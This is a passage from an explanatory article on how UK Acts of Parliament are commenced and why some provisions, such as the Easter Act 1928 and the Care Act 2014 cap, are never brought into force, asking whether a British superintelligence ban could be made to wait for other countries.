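# Ministerial commencement powers and Acts of Parliament never brought into force: could a British superintelligence ban wait for other countries?

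## How does an Act of Parliament come into force?

An Act of Parliament is the highest form of law in the United Kingdom. It begins as a bill, a draft law that the House of Commons and the House of Lords debate and may amend. When the two Houses agree on a text, the bill goes to the monarch for Royal Assent, the formal approval that makes it an Act. No monarch has refused since 1708. A provision of an Act begins to have legal effect at its commencement, which may come on the day of Royal Assent, years later or never.

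Many Acts let a minister choose the date they come into force, and some provisions remain out of force indefinitely. *Legislation Watch* (2026), a running commentary by the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, cites an estimate that 480 Acts from 1960 to 2020 have at least one provision that was never fully in force. Parliament could use the same gap between Royal Assent and commencement to pass a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, that would start only once other countries had passed their own bans. Whether the ban ever started would depend first on the ordinary rules of commencement.

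### How an Act gets its start date

The default rule is in section 4 of the Interpretation Act 1978, which contains standard rules for reading other Acts. If an Act sets a day for coming into force, it does so at the beginning of that day. If it sets no day, it comes into force at the beginning of the day it receives Royal Assent. An Act that sets no day and receives Assent at three in the afternoon therefore counts as having been in force since midnight.

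Before 1793, an Act could take effect months before it was passed. Judges treated a whole session of Parliament as a single day, so an Act with no stated commencement date took effect from the first day of the session. The Acts of Parliament (Commencement) Act 1793 ended this by requiring the Clerk of the Parliaments, a senior official of the House of Lords, to write the date of Royal Assent on every Act. That date became the commencement date of any Act that did not specify another.

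Most modern Acts do have a commencement clause, usually near the end. It takes one of four forms, and a single Act may mix them:

- a fixed calendar date
- a period after Royal Assent, often two months
- a day that a minister "may" appoint
- a stated event, such as the entry into force of a treaty

The two-month period reflects official practice. The UK government's *Handling a bill in Parliament* says that, without good reason, an Act should not come into force sooner than two months after Royal Assent (three months for a consolidation Act, which gathers existing law into one text).

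The third form is a commencement power. A minister uses it by making a commencement order, a short legal instrument that names the provisions and the day they start. Recent Acts usually call these instruments regulations. Older ones often require an Order in Council, which the monarch formally makes on ministers' advice. The word "may" in the power permits the minister to appoint a day but does not require it. The power does not expire unless Parliament has written a time limit into the Act.

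The fourth form, an automatic trigger, takes effect without anyone signing an order. The difficulty is in the wording, since people must be able to tell from the text whether the event has happened and on what day. Parliament can also require a minister to make an order once an event has happened. Under the Parliamentary Voting System and Constituencies Act 2011, the minister had to bring a new voting system for the House of Commons into force if a referendum approved it and new constituency boundaries were ready, and had to repeal the relevant provisions if voters rejected it. Voters rejected the change in May 2011, and the repeal followed.

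The minister's power to appoint a start date comes from the Act itself, so the section that grants it has to be in force first. Drafters therefore start the commencement section on the day of Royal Assent. A typical modern example is section 49 of the Sentencing Act 2026, an Act that changes how long many prisoners in England and Wales spend in custody. By default, the Act's provisions start on whatever day the Secretary of State appoints by regulations. Section 49 itself started on the day the Act passed, along with every power in the Act to make regulations, rules or orders. Some other sections started automatically after two months.

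Section 49 also allows different days "for different purposes or areas". A minister can start one section before another, or start the same section first in one region or for one class of case. The minister may also make transitional provisions for people whose cases span the change. The table shows how far apart the start dates of a single Act can be. Its dates come from section 49 and from two prison charities' publications, the Prison Reform Trust's *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) and the Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when*.

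| Start | Provisions of the Sentencing Act 2026 | How the date arose |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Commencement clause, powers to make regulations, two sections aligning military with civilian justice | Day of Royal Assent |
| 22 March 2026 | Presumption that short prison sentences will be suspended, and other sentencing changes | Two months after Assent |
| 31 March 2026 | Longer fixed periods back in prison for people who break release conditions | Minister's choice |
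| 1 June 2026 | Easier ending of supervision for people released from indefinite sentences | Minister's choice |
| 1 October 2026 to 8 June 2027 | Earlier release from fixed-length sentences, in ten steps | Minister's choice, after a change of plan |
| No date as of September 2026 | Removal of the minimum time in custody before deportation | Awaiting a minister's decision |

Parliament has little oversight of these choices. Commencement orders are statutory instruments, the main kind of law that ministers make under powers in an Act. Ministers must lay many statutory instruments before Parliament, meaning that they formally present the text, and either House can then block most of these. Ministers do not normally lay commencement orders, as the Hansard Society notes in its glossary, and neither House votes on them. The one routine check is by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments,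 whose members come from both Houses. It considers whether the minister had the legal power to make the instrument and whether the drafting is sound, but not whether the date is a good one. Its remit includes instruments that ministers have not laid, and its *Forty-sixth Report of Session 2024–26* covers a set of commencement regulations for a planning Act of 2023.

### What an uncommenced provision can do

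An uncommenced provision is one that Parliament has passed and not repealed but that is not yet in force. Nobody can commit an offence under it or claim a right from it, and courts cannot apply it. Any older rule it would replace stays in force in the meantime. The government's statute website used the label "prospective" for provisions of the Sentencing Act 2026 that had never come into force.

A provision that has not been commenced stays on the statute book until Parliament repeals it, and so does the power to commence it. The courts recognised in 1995 that ministers have a duty to keep under consideration whether to use that power. Section 15 of the Care Act 2014, which provides for a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care, has never come into force, and successive governments delayed, redesigned and then dropped the policy. The Hansard Society points out that a government that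 wanted the cap might not need a new Act, because it could commence section 15.

Preparation can begin before an Act comes into force. An Act may give someone the power to make regulations, appoint people, give notices, prescribe forms or do anything else for its purposes. Under section 13 of the Interpretation Act 1978, the holder can use that power at any time after the Act has passed, even if the provision containing it is not yet in force. The Act can exclude this rule, and the early use must be "necessary or expedient" for bringing the Act into force or for giving it full effect once it is in force.

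Suppose an Act sets up a licensing authority and makes it a crime to trade without a licence. Before commencement, the minister could appoint the authority's members and make regulations on what an application must contain, so that the scheme works from its first day. Nobody could be prosecuted for trading without a licence, because the offence would not yet exist. Section 13 can also help if the drafters forgot to bring the commencement clause into force on the day of Assent. The minister can still use the clause to appoint a day, because doing so is a step towards bringing the Act into force.

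### Changing or cancelling the date

A minister who has appointed a day can usually cancel or change it before it arrives by making a second instrument. Under section 14 of the Interpretation Act, a power to make regulations or orders by statutory instrument normally includes a power to revoke or amend them. The second instrument receives as little parliamentary scrutiny as the first.

Once the appointed day arrives, the provision is in force and the commencement power, which can only start provisions, is spent. Revoking the order would not take the provision out of force. To undo commencement, the government needs either a new Act that repeals or amends the provision or a separate power, already in an Act, to change statutes by regulations. Parliament usually reserves a vote for itself when it grants such a power. A minister acting alone can therefore keep a law from starting but generally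 cannot stop it once it has started. A ban meant to wait for other countries would be most exposed to a change of government during the wait.

The case for giving ministers this control is practical. The Hansard Society accepts that governments often need time to build administrative systems, write detailed regulations, set up public bodies or find money. The UK government's *Sentencing Act ensuring punishment cuts crime gets Royal Assent*, for example, presents the later start as a help to the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. Such reasons explain why an Act may need months or even a few years before it starts, but they are a much weaker defence of a power with no end date, which the Hansard Society describes as close to a veto over what Parliament has decided.

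### Early release under the Sentencing Act 2026

The Sentencing Act drew most attention for changing release dates, which ministers wanted because prisons were running out of room. Most people serving a standard fixed-length sentence had been leaving custody after 40% or 50% of it, which the Act lowers to one third. For those convicted of serious violent or sexual offences, it lowers the release point from two thirds to one half.

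The Sentencing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 22 January 2026. On 8 June Lord Timpson, then the prisons minister, signed the fourth commencement order under the Act, which set 2 September as the start date for the release provisions. Nottingham Trent University's *Sentencing Act 2026 explainer* (2026) still gave that date in mid-July. Andy Burnham then became Prime Minister, and in late July his government announced that it intended to pause the changes. The order was already law, but the release provisions were not yet in force. The Hansard Society thought at the time that ministers might revoke the order.

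They amended it instead, as the Prison Reform Trust records. On 4 August the government moved the first date to 1 October and announced that people serving sentences for rape, serious child sexual offences and grooming would not benefit. On 30 August it added manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving and some older child sex offences to the excluded offences. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026), Burnham said he had wanted to go further but could not without risking the collapse of the prison system within months.

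The rest of the timetable stayed as it was. The new release points apply first to sentences of less than 575 days, then to longer ones in nine further steps, ending on 8 June 2027 with sentences of more than about twelve years. Prisoners already past their new release point on the date set for their sentence length leave that day, and others leave when they reach that point. On 30 September, Hewson (2026) reported in *PRT comment* that the first releases would begin the next day. In the Howard League's *Early release and the progression model* (2026), Andrew Neilson cites Ministry of Justice estimates that the ten steps will release 4,500 people already in prison and that the new exclusions rule out 1,400. He also says prison staff could hardly plan over the summer because nobody knew what would start or when.

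Postponing a start by four weeks is an ordinary use of a commencement power, but excluding some offences is more unusual. Parliament had debated the release of violent and sexual offenders only months earlier, and had passed the Act with them included. Because ministers may appoint different days for different purposes, they could start the release provisions for some offences and appoint no day for others. In *Prisoner release*, published on 22 September, the Hansard Society objects that ministers were using a power ordinarily used to bring a law into force to reshape, perhaps indefinitely, a policy that Parliament had approved. The Society wants the government to say whether the exclusions are temporary. If they are permanent, it asks whether ministers should have to return to Parliament, either with regulations that need its approval or with a new Act. Meanwhile, the earlier release points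 remain uncommenced for the excluded offences, and a later minister could start them with one more instrument and no vote.

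## Why has the Easter Act 1928 never been brought into force?

The Easter Act 1928 would fix Easter Day within one week in April. It received Royal Assent on 3 August 1928 and is now dormant, meaning it has not been brought into force and no minister plans to set a date for doing so. Ministers at first waited for European governments and the Christian churches to agree to the change, and later for the churches alone, though the Act requires neither agreement.

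### What the Act requires

Under the Calendar (New Style) Act 1750, Easter Day is the first Sunday after the full moon that falls on or next after 21 March, so its date ranges from 22 March to 25 April. Section 1 of the Easter Act 1928 would make it the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April, a date between 9 and 15 April. The new rule would apply from "the calendar year next but one" after commencement, so if the Act came into force in 2027, the first Easter under it would be in 2029.

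Section 2(2) sets out how to commence the Act:

1. Before drafting an order, ministers must have regard to "any opinion officially expressed by any Church or other Christian body".
2. They lay a draft Order in Council before both Houses of Parliament.
3. Both Houses must approve the draft, either as it stands or with changes on which they agree.
4. The monarch makes the Order, which fixes the date of commencement.

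These steps are unusually demanding, because most modern commencement orders need no vote. Even so, having regard to an opinion only means considering it, so no church has to consent. Section 2(2) does not mention other countries, and the Act mentions territories overseas only to say where it could apply within the British Empire. The government's statute website still labels section 2 of the Easter Act 1928 "prospective".

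### Who wanted a fixed Easter

The demand for a fixed Easter came from business. Its main champion was Lord Desborough, who had chaired a congress of the British Empire's chambers of commerce in 1920. In Hansard (1928), the official record of parliamentary debates, he cites unanimous resolutions for a fixed Easter from that congress and from a 1923 congress in Rome of chambers from 37 nations. Drapers brought out their spring fashions at Easter and disliked its changing date. Desborough also had letters from bodies representing 800,000 cotton workers, whose main holiday, Whitsun, moves with Easter. Schools and universities wanted terms of even length. A railway company whose accounts ran to 31 March could have two Easters in one financial year and none in another.

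Captain Bourne, Conservative MP for Oxford, introduced a private member's bill, which comes from a backbencher rather than a minister. According to Hansard (1928), he told the Commons on 17 February that Britain could not fix Easter "with a total disregard of what the rest of the world is doing". He had therefore included a clause that kept the bill out of force until the government made an Order in Council. In the meantime, ministers could return to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and seek agreement at least among the western European powers. Another supporter, who had followed the League's discussions for the chambers of commerce, compared the plan to ratifying a treaty on condition that other nations ratified it too.

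Opponents noticed that the bill contained no such condition. Major Kindersley pointed out that a government could make the Order without anyone's agreement, and wanted at least a vote of both Houses first. Lord Hugh Cecil, who sat for Oxford University, thought the government should inquire and negotiate before Parliament decided.

The Home Secretary, Sir William Joynson-Hicks, preferred to legislate before consulting other countries, because he thought it useless to ask their views unless Britain could say it was "prepared to do this if they were agreed". If the bill passed, he would take it as an instruction to negotiate. He would call a conference of the main commercial nations and take the Archbishop of Canterbury's advice on how to approach the other churches. He said he had no intention of rushing the change through, and to prove it he offered a clause requiring a Commons vote before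 any Order. Several MPs supported the bill on the strength of these assurances.

### How the churches got into the Act

When the bill returned to the Commons on 15 June, it required both Houses to approve any Order, as Kindersley had wanted, but did not mention the churches. Cecil proposed that, before any Order, the Home Secretary should have to certify that a fixed date was "generally acceptable to Christian people throughout Christendom" and that the governing bodies of the Church of England approved. Sir Vivian Henderson, the junior Home Office minister, objected that the other parties to the negotiations would know they had a veto, and that Parliament ought to stay free to decide (Hansard, 1928). Other MPs called the test unworkable. One of them, Tinker, asked whether "generally" meant 90 per cent and predicted that with such a clause the bill might not take effect until 1950.

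Cecil withdrew his amendment after Bourne offered to accept a weaker one from Sir Henry Slesser, the bill's leading opponent. Slesser's version required only that "regard shall be had" to any official opinion of the Church of England, the Roman Catholic Church and other Christian bodies. He said the phrase would compel a minister to obtain those opinions and not ignore them, without requiring a particular method.

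On 23 July, the Lords replaced the two named churches with "any Church or other Christian body" after complaints that the clause had left out the Church of Scotland. Lord Birkenhead, speaking for the government, said the clause required ministers to consult the churches and consider their views, but not to accept them (Hansard, 1928). He argued that legally requiring an outside body's consent would reduce Parliament's authority, and that a formal veto would make negotiation harder. He added that either House could refuse to approve the Order if a future government treated the churches unreasonably. The Archbishop of Canterbury agreed that the clause gave no church an absolute veto.

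Slesser wanted the Order to be able to name another Sunday, in case the other countries preferred one. Henderson replied that a definite proposal was easier to negotiate than an open question, and the Commons rejected Slesser's idea. Slesser thought this restricted the government before the talks began, because Britain would need a new Act to accept if the rest of Europe offered the following week. In the bill's last Commons debate he said that neither the churches nor the other countries would ever agree to it. He did not bother to vote against a measure he considered "innocuous and largely impotent". Bourne replied that, if the Act did nothing else, it would open negotiations.

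### The League of Nations and a circle of conditions

The government wrote to other European governments, and the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, reported the results in June 1931 (Hansard, 1931).

| Reply on a fixed Easter | Governments |
|---|---|
| Favourable, subject to conditions | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Switzerland |
| Sent to a committee | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal |
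| Mainly a matter for the churches | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia |
| Noncommittal | Albania, Norway, Spain, Sweden |
| No answer | Greece, Latvia |

No government refused, but none agreed outright. Another minister had admitted the day before that some of the Empire's self-governing Dominions, which the Act left free to choose, had not replied, and that those that had were not unanimous (Hansard, 1931).

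The League had been working on the question since 1923. A committee that included representatives of the Vatican, the Orthodox Ecumenical Patriarch and the Archbishop of Canterbury found no doctrinal objection to a fixed Easter, but concluded that no change was practicable until the religious authorities agreed among themselves. In October 1931 a League conference on communications and transit recorded that certain governments thought a fixed Easter would serve the common good, and that most of those with an opinion preferred the Sunday named in the British Act. Britain endorsed this declaration. The League then consulted the religious authorities by letter, which Hansard (1933) dates to May 1932.

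The fullest account of what the churches wanted is a speech by Cosmo Lang, by then Archbishop of Canterbury, in Hansard (1932). The Church of England liked the idea of a fixed Easter but would not consent unless the other great churches did. The Orthodox Church was willing to change, subject to common agreement, and eighty-two Protestant churches and federations had written in support. Lang concluded that the change depended on the Vatican. In 1921 a cardinal had suggested, unofficially, that the Vatican would accept it if the principal governments asked for it almost unanimously. But the Vatican later told the League of Nations that it saw no sufficient reason to alter an ancient custom, and that even if the general good demanded a change, it would consider one only on the advice of an ecumenical council, a rare assembly of the church's bishops.

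By then nearly everyone was waiting for someone else. Ten governments left the matter to the churches. Canterbury and the Orthodox waited for Rome, which had at one point looked to the governments. Joynson-Hicks had hoped that a British Act would break this kind of deadlock, but Britain's own move was also conditional, so the Act mostly added another party that was waiting for the others.

In the same 1932 debate the government's spokesman told the Lords that there could be "no question of an indefinite postponement". The League's report on the churches' replies came out in August 1934. On 20 December the Home Secretary, Sir John Gilmour, announced that "in view of the difficulty of securing international agreement" the government would take no further action "at the present time" (Hansard, 1934). No later government has brought the Act into force.

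### From consultation to agreement

Gilmour's reason was international. In Hansard (1936), a junior minister still gave two obstacles, disagreement among nations and disagreement among Christian communities. Over the next few years, ministers stopped citing disagreement among nations. When an MP complained in 1938 about the harm to spring trade, Sir Samuel Hoare, then Home Secretary, replied in Hansard's *Easter Act* that this did not alter "the political condition" that the religious communities had to agree first. That description was accurate, but a year later, in Hansard (1939), he wrongly said it was "impossible" to bring the Act into force without their agreement.

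After the war James Chuter Ede gave the same reason, saying in Hansard (1946) that no Order existed because the churches had reached no general agreement. In a Commons debate in March 1948 he conceded there was a good case for fixing Easter. The Spectator's *A Fixed Easter?* (1948) reports that he stressed the Act's requirement to have regard to the churches. In Hansard (1951) he went further and said that no Order "can be made" until the churches agreed. As a statement of law, that is wrong, because it gives the churches the veto that Birkenhead had told the Lords they would not have.

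Ministers also differed on how much agreement was required, and Parliament voted on none of their versions. R. A. Butler's test in Hansard (1957) was whether "the general body of Christian opinion" favoured the Act. The test in Hansard (1972) was agreement between the major churches, and in Hansard (1976) it was their "full concurrence", which is close to the certificate that Cecil proposed and withdrew in 1928.

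The Act has remained out of force despite frequent reminders. Hansard's index lists about ninety debates and answers that mention it between 1928 and 2001. Two attempts to change the law also failed. In 1951 the MP Richard Acland tried to remove the clause on the churches, as Who Runs Britain's *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?* recounts. In 1999 the Lords debated a bill to bring the Act into force, but its sponsor withdrew the bill after second reading.

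After seventy years of waiting for agreement, the churches were less willing to accept a fixed Easter in 1999 than when Parliament passed the Act. Law & Religion UK's *The date of Easter* (2015) quotes Richard Harries, then Bishop of Oxford, from that year's debate. He said the churches were trying to agree on a common Easter for East and West, which would still follow the moon but use better astronomy. He expected churches of all denominations to oppose a fixed date "very strongly", whereas Lang had called himself cordially in favour of one. Agreement on the common date would not have satisfied the Act's supporters, because Easter would still have moved from year to year.

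Recent ministers have described the legal steps more carefully and reached the same result. In March 2015 Jo Swinson, a business minister, set out the Order, the two votes and the duty to have regard to church opinion, then said there was "no indication" that the churches were keen. A slightly more favourable reply, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Easter Act 1928* (2016), said the government would consider commencing the Act if the churches agreed to fix Easter, depending on the date they chose. According to the National Secular Society's *Minister* (2022), the government's position in 2022 was that it could not fix the Easter holiday without church support.

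The latest answer is from 13 April 2026. A peer had asked which department was responsible for considering commencement, when it had last reviewed the matter and what the outcome was. In Parallel Parliament's *Easter Act 1928* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the Department for Business and Trade is responsible and keeps the matter under review, including whether the churches agree. She said the government had no plans to commence the Act, but gave no date or outcome for any review.

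### How good a precedent is it?

The Easter Act has no reciprocity condition, which is a term under which a law starts or applies only when other countries have adopted similar rules. Its sponsors said repeatedly in debate that they expected international agreement, but the Act's text does not require it. People who want a British law to wait for the rest of the world might cite the Act as a warning, but British laws with an express foreign condition are better evidence of how such conditions work.

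In their defence, the ministers who waited did roughly what Joynson-Hicks had told the Commons he would do, and MPs had supported the bill on that basis. A draft Order without church support might have failed, because Lang warned in 1932 that he would speak strongly against one and either House could have stopped it. If Britain had acted alone, its businesses would have had different holidays from their customers on the Continent.

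This defence is strongest for the years up to 1934. Joynson-Hicks had promised to report to the Commons if he obtained the churches' concurrence, but neither his promise nor the Act covered what would happen if he did not. No minister had to tell Parliament that the talks had failed, propose repeal or make a decision by a set date, and the Act had no expiry clause. A refusal to act "at the present time" could therefore last for more than ninety years. Ministers could have laid a draft order before Parliament and let the two Houses judge whether partial agreement was enough. Lang thought Parliament was entitled to fix the public holiday even if the churches then kept Easter on another day, though he would have regretted the split.

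Leaving the condition out of the Act also meant that nobody had to specify how many churches must agree, or whether the largest counted for more. In 1938 Hoare declined to say which denomination was the most important. Agreement among European governments had been half the aim in 1928, but ministers could drop it from the test without an amendment or a vote. A written condition would at least have let Parliament hold ministers to it.

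Governments also had little to lose by delaying. A moving Easter is a nuisance, but as Harries pointed out in 1999, anyone can work out its date many years ahead and plan around it. The traders and teachers who wanted the change could show little harm beyond inconvenience.

A ban on a dangerous technology would create different incentives from a fixed Easter. Countries gain from sharing a date for Easter, so if France, Germany and the Vatican had all adopted the April Sunday, British ministers would have had good reason to follow at once. But a country that keeps developing a valuable technology while its rivals stop may gain a lead, so agreement abroad could make ministers less willing to start the British ban. In that case, leaving the final step to their discretion would be riskier than it was with Easter.

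Waiting to bring a superintelligence ban into force could also do harm that no later commencement order could undo. That should put far more pressure on ministers than the drapers did, although companies with large investments in the technology would press for delay, and the Easter Act never had opponents of that kind. It would also be harder to confirm that other countries had agreed. Anyone can see on which Sunday a country keeps Easter, but a state might pass a ban and quietly fail to enforce it, so a British minister who doubted the foreign bans might have legitimate reasons to wait.

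## How many Acts remain uncommenced, and why?

The Easter Act is unusual because none of it is in force. Far more often, ministers bring most of an Act into force but leave out a section, a schedule or a whole Part. Nobody has an exact count of such Acts. The House of Lords Library produced the best-known estimate, 480 Acts, in 2022. Earlier figures are much lower, but they measure different things, so they cannot show how fast the number has grown.

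### What the counts measure

The Hansard Society describes the 480 as Acts with at least one provision that has never been brought fully into force. Lord Norton of Louth, a Conservative peer and professor of government, seems to have been referring to the same work in a January 2022 debate, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Legislation* (2022). He cited a study that found over 480 Acts with a section or schedule "not yet commenced". The two descriptions differ slightly, because a provision that Parliament repeals before it starts has never been in force but is no longer waiting for a minister to commence it. The estimate could therefore include Acts whose only uncommenced provisions have been repealed, or it could be limited to Acts with provisions that ministers could still commence.

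The 1993 figure is rougher. A peer asked which Acts passed since 1920 were still wholly or partly unimplemented. Lord Mackay, then Lord Chancellor, answered that identifying them accurately would cost too much, but that he believed there were about 120 (Hansard, 1993).

Two years later, in July 1995, a junior minister in his department told the MP Gordon Prentice that about 100 Acts from 1990 or earlier were not fully in force. In November the minister gave him a list of only ten Acts passed since 1979 (Hansard (1995)). The answers probably differ because the November list contained only Acts with nothing in force and no fixed start date.

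Any list drawn up on a single day mixes Acts that are about to start with Acts that may never start. Six of those ten Acts had passed earlier in 1995, and one of the six, the Landlord and Tenant (Covenants) Act, came into force on 1 January 1996, two months after the list. The Antarctic Minerals Act 1989, also on the list, had been waiting six years. When a peer asked about uncommenced legislation in April 2026, UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, named one Act, which had received Royal Assent on 18 March and was due to start on 19 May (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

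The July 1995 answer shows the same effect. About 40 of the 100 Acts dated from 1986 to 1990, about 20 from 1981 to 1985, and about 40 from before 1981. Some of the newer Acts were probably going to be brought into force later.

| Date of count | Acts covered | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Passed since 1920 | About 120 | Wholly or partly uncommenced, as the Lord Chancellor believed |
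| July 1995 | Passed by 1990 and still on the statute book | About 100 of 3,300 | Not fully in force |
| November 1995 | Passed since 1979 | 10 | Apparently nothing in force and no fixed date |
| March 1997 | Passed from May 1979 to December 1992 | 69 of 810 | Not fully in force |
| June 2010 | Passed since 1997 | 147 | At least one section or schedule never started |
| 2022 | Passed from 1960 to 2020 | 480 | At least one provision never fully in force |

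The 1997 count is the most useful, because it gives the total number of Acts and leaves out those less than four years old. It comes from *Bringing Acts of Parliament into Force*, a government report requested by a Lords committee. Lord Nathan, a crossbench peer, used its figures in the Lords that July to calculate that 8.5% of the Acts passed in the period were still not fully in force, and he predicted a higher share for the years after 1992 (Hansard, 1997). He also said that Acts were increasingly giving ministers commencement powers without a time limit. If he was right, the number of uncommenced provisions has probably grown, but the counts cannot show by how much.

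All but one of these figures count an Act once, however much of it is not in force. Lord McIntosh, who replied to Nathan for the government, said that most of the 69 Acts had only one or two uncommenced sections. Norton compiled the 2010 count from a government answer and described it in a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2013). Only one of the 147 Acts he counted was wholly uncommenced. Another had 45 sections and seven schedules that were not in force or only partly in force.

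The proportion of an Act left uncommenced is a poor guide to whether the rest will come into force. A Home Office list from January 1978 shows that only section 13 of the Bail Act 1976 was in force, while the Guard Dogs Act 1975 was in force except for a few sections, including those on licensing guard dog kennels (Hansard, 1978). The rest of the Bail Act came into force three months later and still governs bail in England and Wales, but the kennel licensing scheme never started.

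### Why nobody keeps a full list

MPs and peers have been asking for a list of uncommenced legislation since at least the 1970s. In November 1977 Michael Foot, then Leader of the House of Commons, told an MP that the government kept no central record and could compile one only at "disproportionate cost" (Hansard (1977)). The MP then put a similar question to just the Home Secretary, who produced the 1978 list. Margaret Thatcher declined to give a list in 1983 because of the cost (Hansard (1983)), and a junior minister gave the same reason in 2001 (Hansard (2001)).

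Compiling a list takes work, because a single section can have several start dates, and someone has to read every commencement order to know what remains uncommenced. But the 1997 report and the 2010 answer show that the government can produce a list when it decides to. McIntosh's better argument against a complete list was that it would be swamped by trivial examples, meaning recent Acts that nobody would expect to be in force yet.

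McIntosh also said that a public database of statute law, first promised for 1997, would be ready in 1999. A database now exists at legislation.gov.uk, the government's statute website. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office says that it has no central database of uncommenced sections but that the website shows each Act's status. Readers can use the site to check a particular Act, but it does not give a total. Lawyers also use commercial guides such as LexisNexis' *Halsbury's Is it in Force?*, which covers Acts passed since 1960.

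In April 2026 a peer asked how many Acts have uncommenced provisions, how many such provisions there are, and how they are distributed across departments. The reply in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) contains no figures and leaves each department to keep its uncommenced legislation under review. The peer also asked how a new Secretary of State learns which provisions are not yet in force, and this too was left to each department (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers change often, so a provision can become dormant simply because nobody tells the next minister about it.

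### Provisions that were never certain to start

Some provisions are meant to stay unused unless something goes wrong. McIntosh cited a schedule to the Representation of the People Act 1985 that a minister could bring into force only to prevent serious abuse of postal voting in Northern Ireland. In the 2013 debate Lord Gardiner, replying for the government, cited the Electronic Communications Act 2000, which contained a scheme of regulation for use if the industry failed to regulate itself. Self-regulation worked, and the scheme lapsed under a five-year time limit in the Act.

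Ministers may also leave an Act uncommenced because circumstances have changed. The Football Spectators Act 1989 would have required football supporters to carry membership cards. The bill was already before Parliament when a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Lord Justice Taylor's inquiry concluded that an identity card scheme was not appropriate, and ministers never introduced it. McIntosh thought it would have been "a great pity" if the scheme had started before Taylor reported. This is a fair defence of commencement powers, since a fixed date might have forced the government either to start a bad scheme or to rush through another Act to stop it.

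In most cases, McIntosh said, the reasons were mundane. Along with money and administration, he mentioned public consultation and the ratification of international conventions.

### Cost: the cap on care charges

Section 15 of the Care Act 2014 would cap what a person in England pays for care over their lifetime, after which their council would cover the costs. The Act leaves the amount of the cap to regulations, so each government has been able to choose its own figure and date.

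A commission under the economist Andrew Dilnot proposed the cap in 2011, at £35,000, according to the timeline in Bridgehead Communications' *England's Social Care Cap* (2026). The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition settled on £72,000, to start in April 2016. The Conservatives promised the cap in their 2015 manifesto and won the election that May. In July they postponed it to April 2020 (Jarrett, *Social care*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2015). Councils had objected to the cost, The Week reports, and in 2017 the government postponed the cap indefinitely.

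Boris Johnson's government revived it in September 2021 with a cap of £86,000 and a start date of October 2023. The National Audit Office's *Reforming adult social care in England* (2023) shows that this time the government allocated £3.6 billion over three years for the new charging system, which included a more generous means test. In November 2022 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, postponed the start again, to October 2025.

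The Nuffield Trust's *What has happened to the funding earmarked for social care reform?* describes how the government diverted the money to prop up the existing care system while the reform was delayed. The Trust cites an Institute for Fiscal Studies estimate that ministers would have to find £4 billion by October 2028. The County Councils Network, which represents many of the councils that would have run the scheme, estimated that it would cost up to £30 billion over nine years.

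Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 29 July the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cancelled the cap. Bridgehead gives the saving as £1.1 billion. A year later the care minister, Stephen Kinnock, said in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services* (2025) that the October 2025 date had been impossible because the previous government had not guaranteed the funding and preparations were behind schedule.

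Cost was only part of the reason. The cap was missing from Labour's 2024 manifesto, and The King's Fund's *Labour never loved the idea of a cap on care costs* describes the cancellation as a government abandoning a policy it was never really committed to. Postponement had made this possible. In 2024 nobody had yet received anything under the cap, but if it had started in 2016, a government would have needed new legislation to end it and would have had to take protection away from people already counting on it.

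According to Full Fact (2026), Section 15 is still not in force while a commission on social care under Baroness Casey prepares its final report, due in summer 2027.

### Failed preparation: charities, divorce and age checks

Lord Nathan's main example of a law that ministers had not thought through was Part III of the Charities Act 1992, which dealt with public collections for charity. In a 1994 report on deregulation, the government admitted to concern about Part III's practical consequences and recommended more consultation. The response, in January 1996, proposed setting up a working group that would meet from that September and bringing Part III into force in June 1998. By July 1997 the group did not exist, and Part III never came into force. Ministers did not bring the replacement scheme in the Charities Act 2006 into force either.

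Part 2 of the Family Law Act 1996 was a much larger reform. A person seeking a divorce in England and Wales generally had to prove adultery, unreasonable behaviour or desertion, or live apart from their spouse for at least two years. Part 2 would have replaced these grounds with a process that began with an information meeting about marriage counselling, mediation and the effects of divorce. Three months after the meeting, the person could file a statement that the marriage had broken down. They would then have to wait at least nine more months, or longer if there were young children.

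The government tested the information meetings before starting the scheme. It hoped they would save some marriages and steer other couples from lawyers to mediation. In early results, only about 7% of those who attended went on to mediation, and many came away more likely to see a solicitor. In June 1999 Lord Irvine, Labour's Lord Chancellor, postponed the scheme. In January 2001 he announced that Part 2 did not work and that he would ask Parliament to repeal it.

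The trial exposed a problem with one stage of the procedure, and it is hard to fault Irvine for acting on it, but the delay that followed is harder to defend. Parliament did not repeal Part 2 until the Children and Families Act 2014, and couples went on using the old grounds until a simpler no-fault law started in April 2022. In effect, the problem with that one stage delayed the whole reform for a generation.

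Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography sites to check that users in the United Kingdom were at least 18. The government appointed the British Board of Film Classification to enforce it. The government missed its planned start in April 2018 and later set a new date of 15 July 2019. Less than four weeks before that date, the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told MPs that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of guidance on the checks, as European Union law then required. He expected a delay of about six months.

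The delay was meant to last six months, but in October 2019 his successor, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not start the age checks and would pursue the same aim through a wider law on online harms. Parliament passed that law as the Online Safety Act 2023, which also provided for the repeal of Part 3. Pornography sites had to introduce strong age checks under the new Act by 25 July 2025, eight years after Parliament had first voted for them. A missed formality would normally delay a measure by a few months, but this one gave a new minister the chance to reconsider the policy.

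### A change of policy or government

Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 followed Lord Justice Leveson's public inquiry into the conduct of the press. It was meant to push newspapers into joining an officially recognised regulator. A publisher that did not join would normally have had to pay the other side's legal costs in cases such as libel, even if it won. Most national newspapers refused to join a recognised regulator and campaigned against the section.

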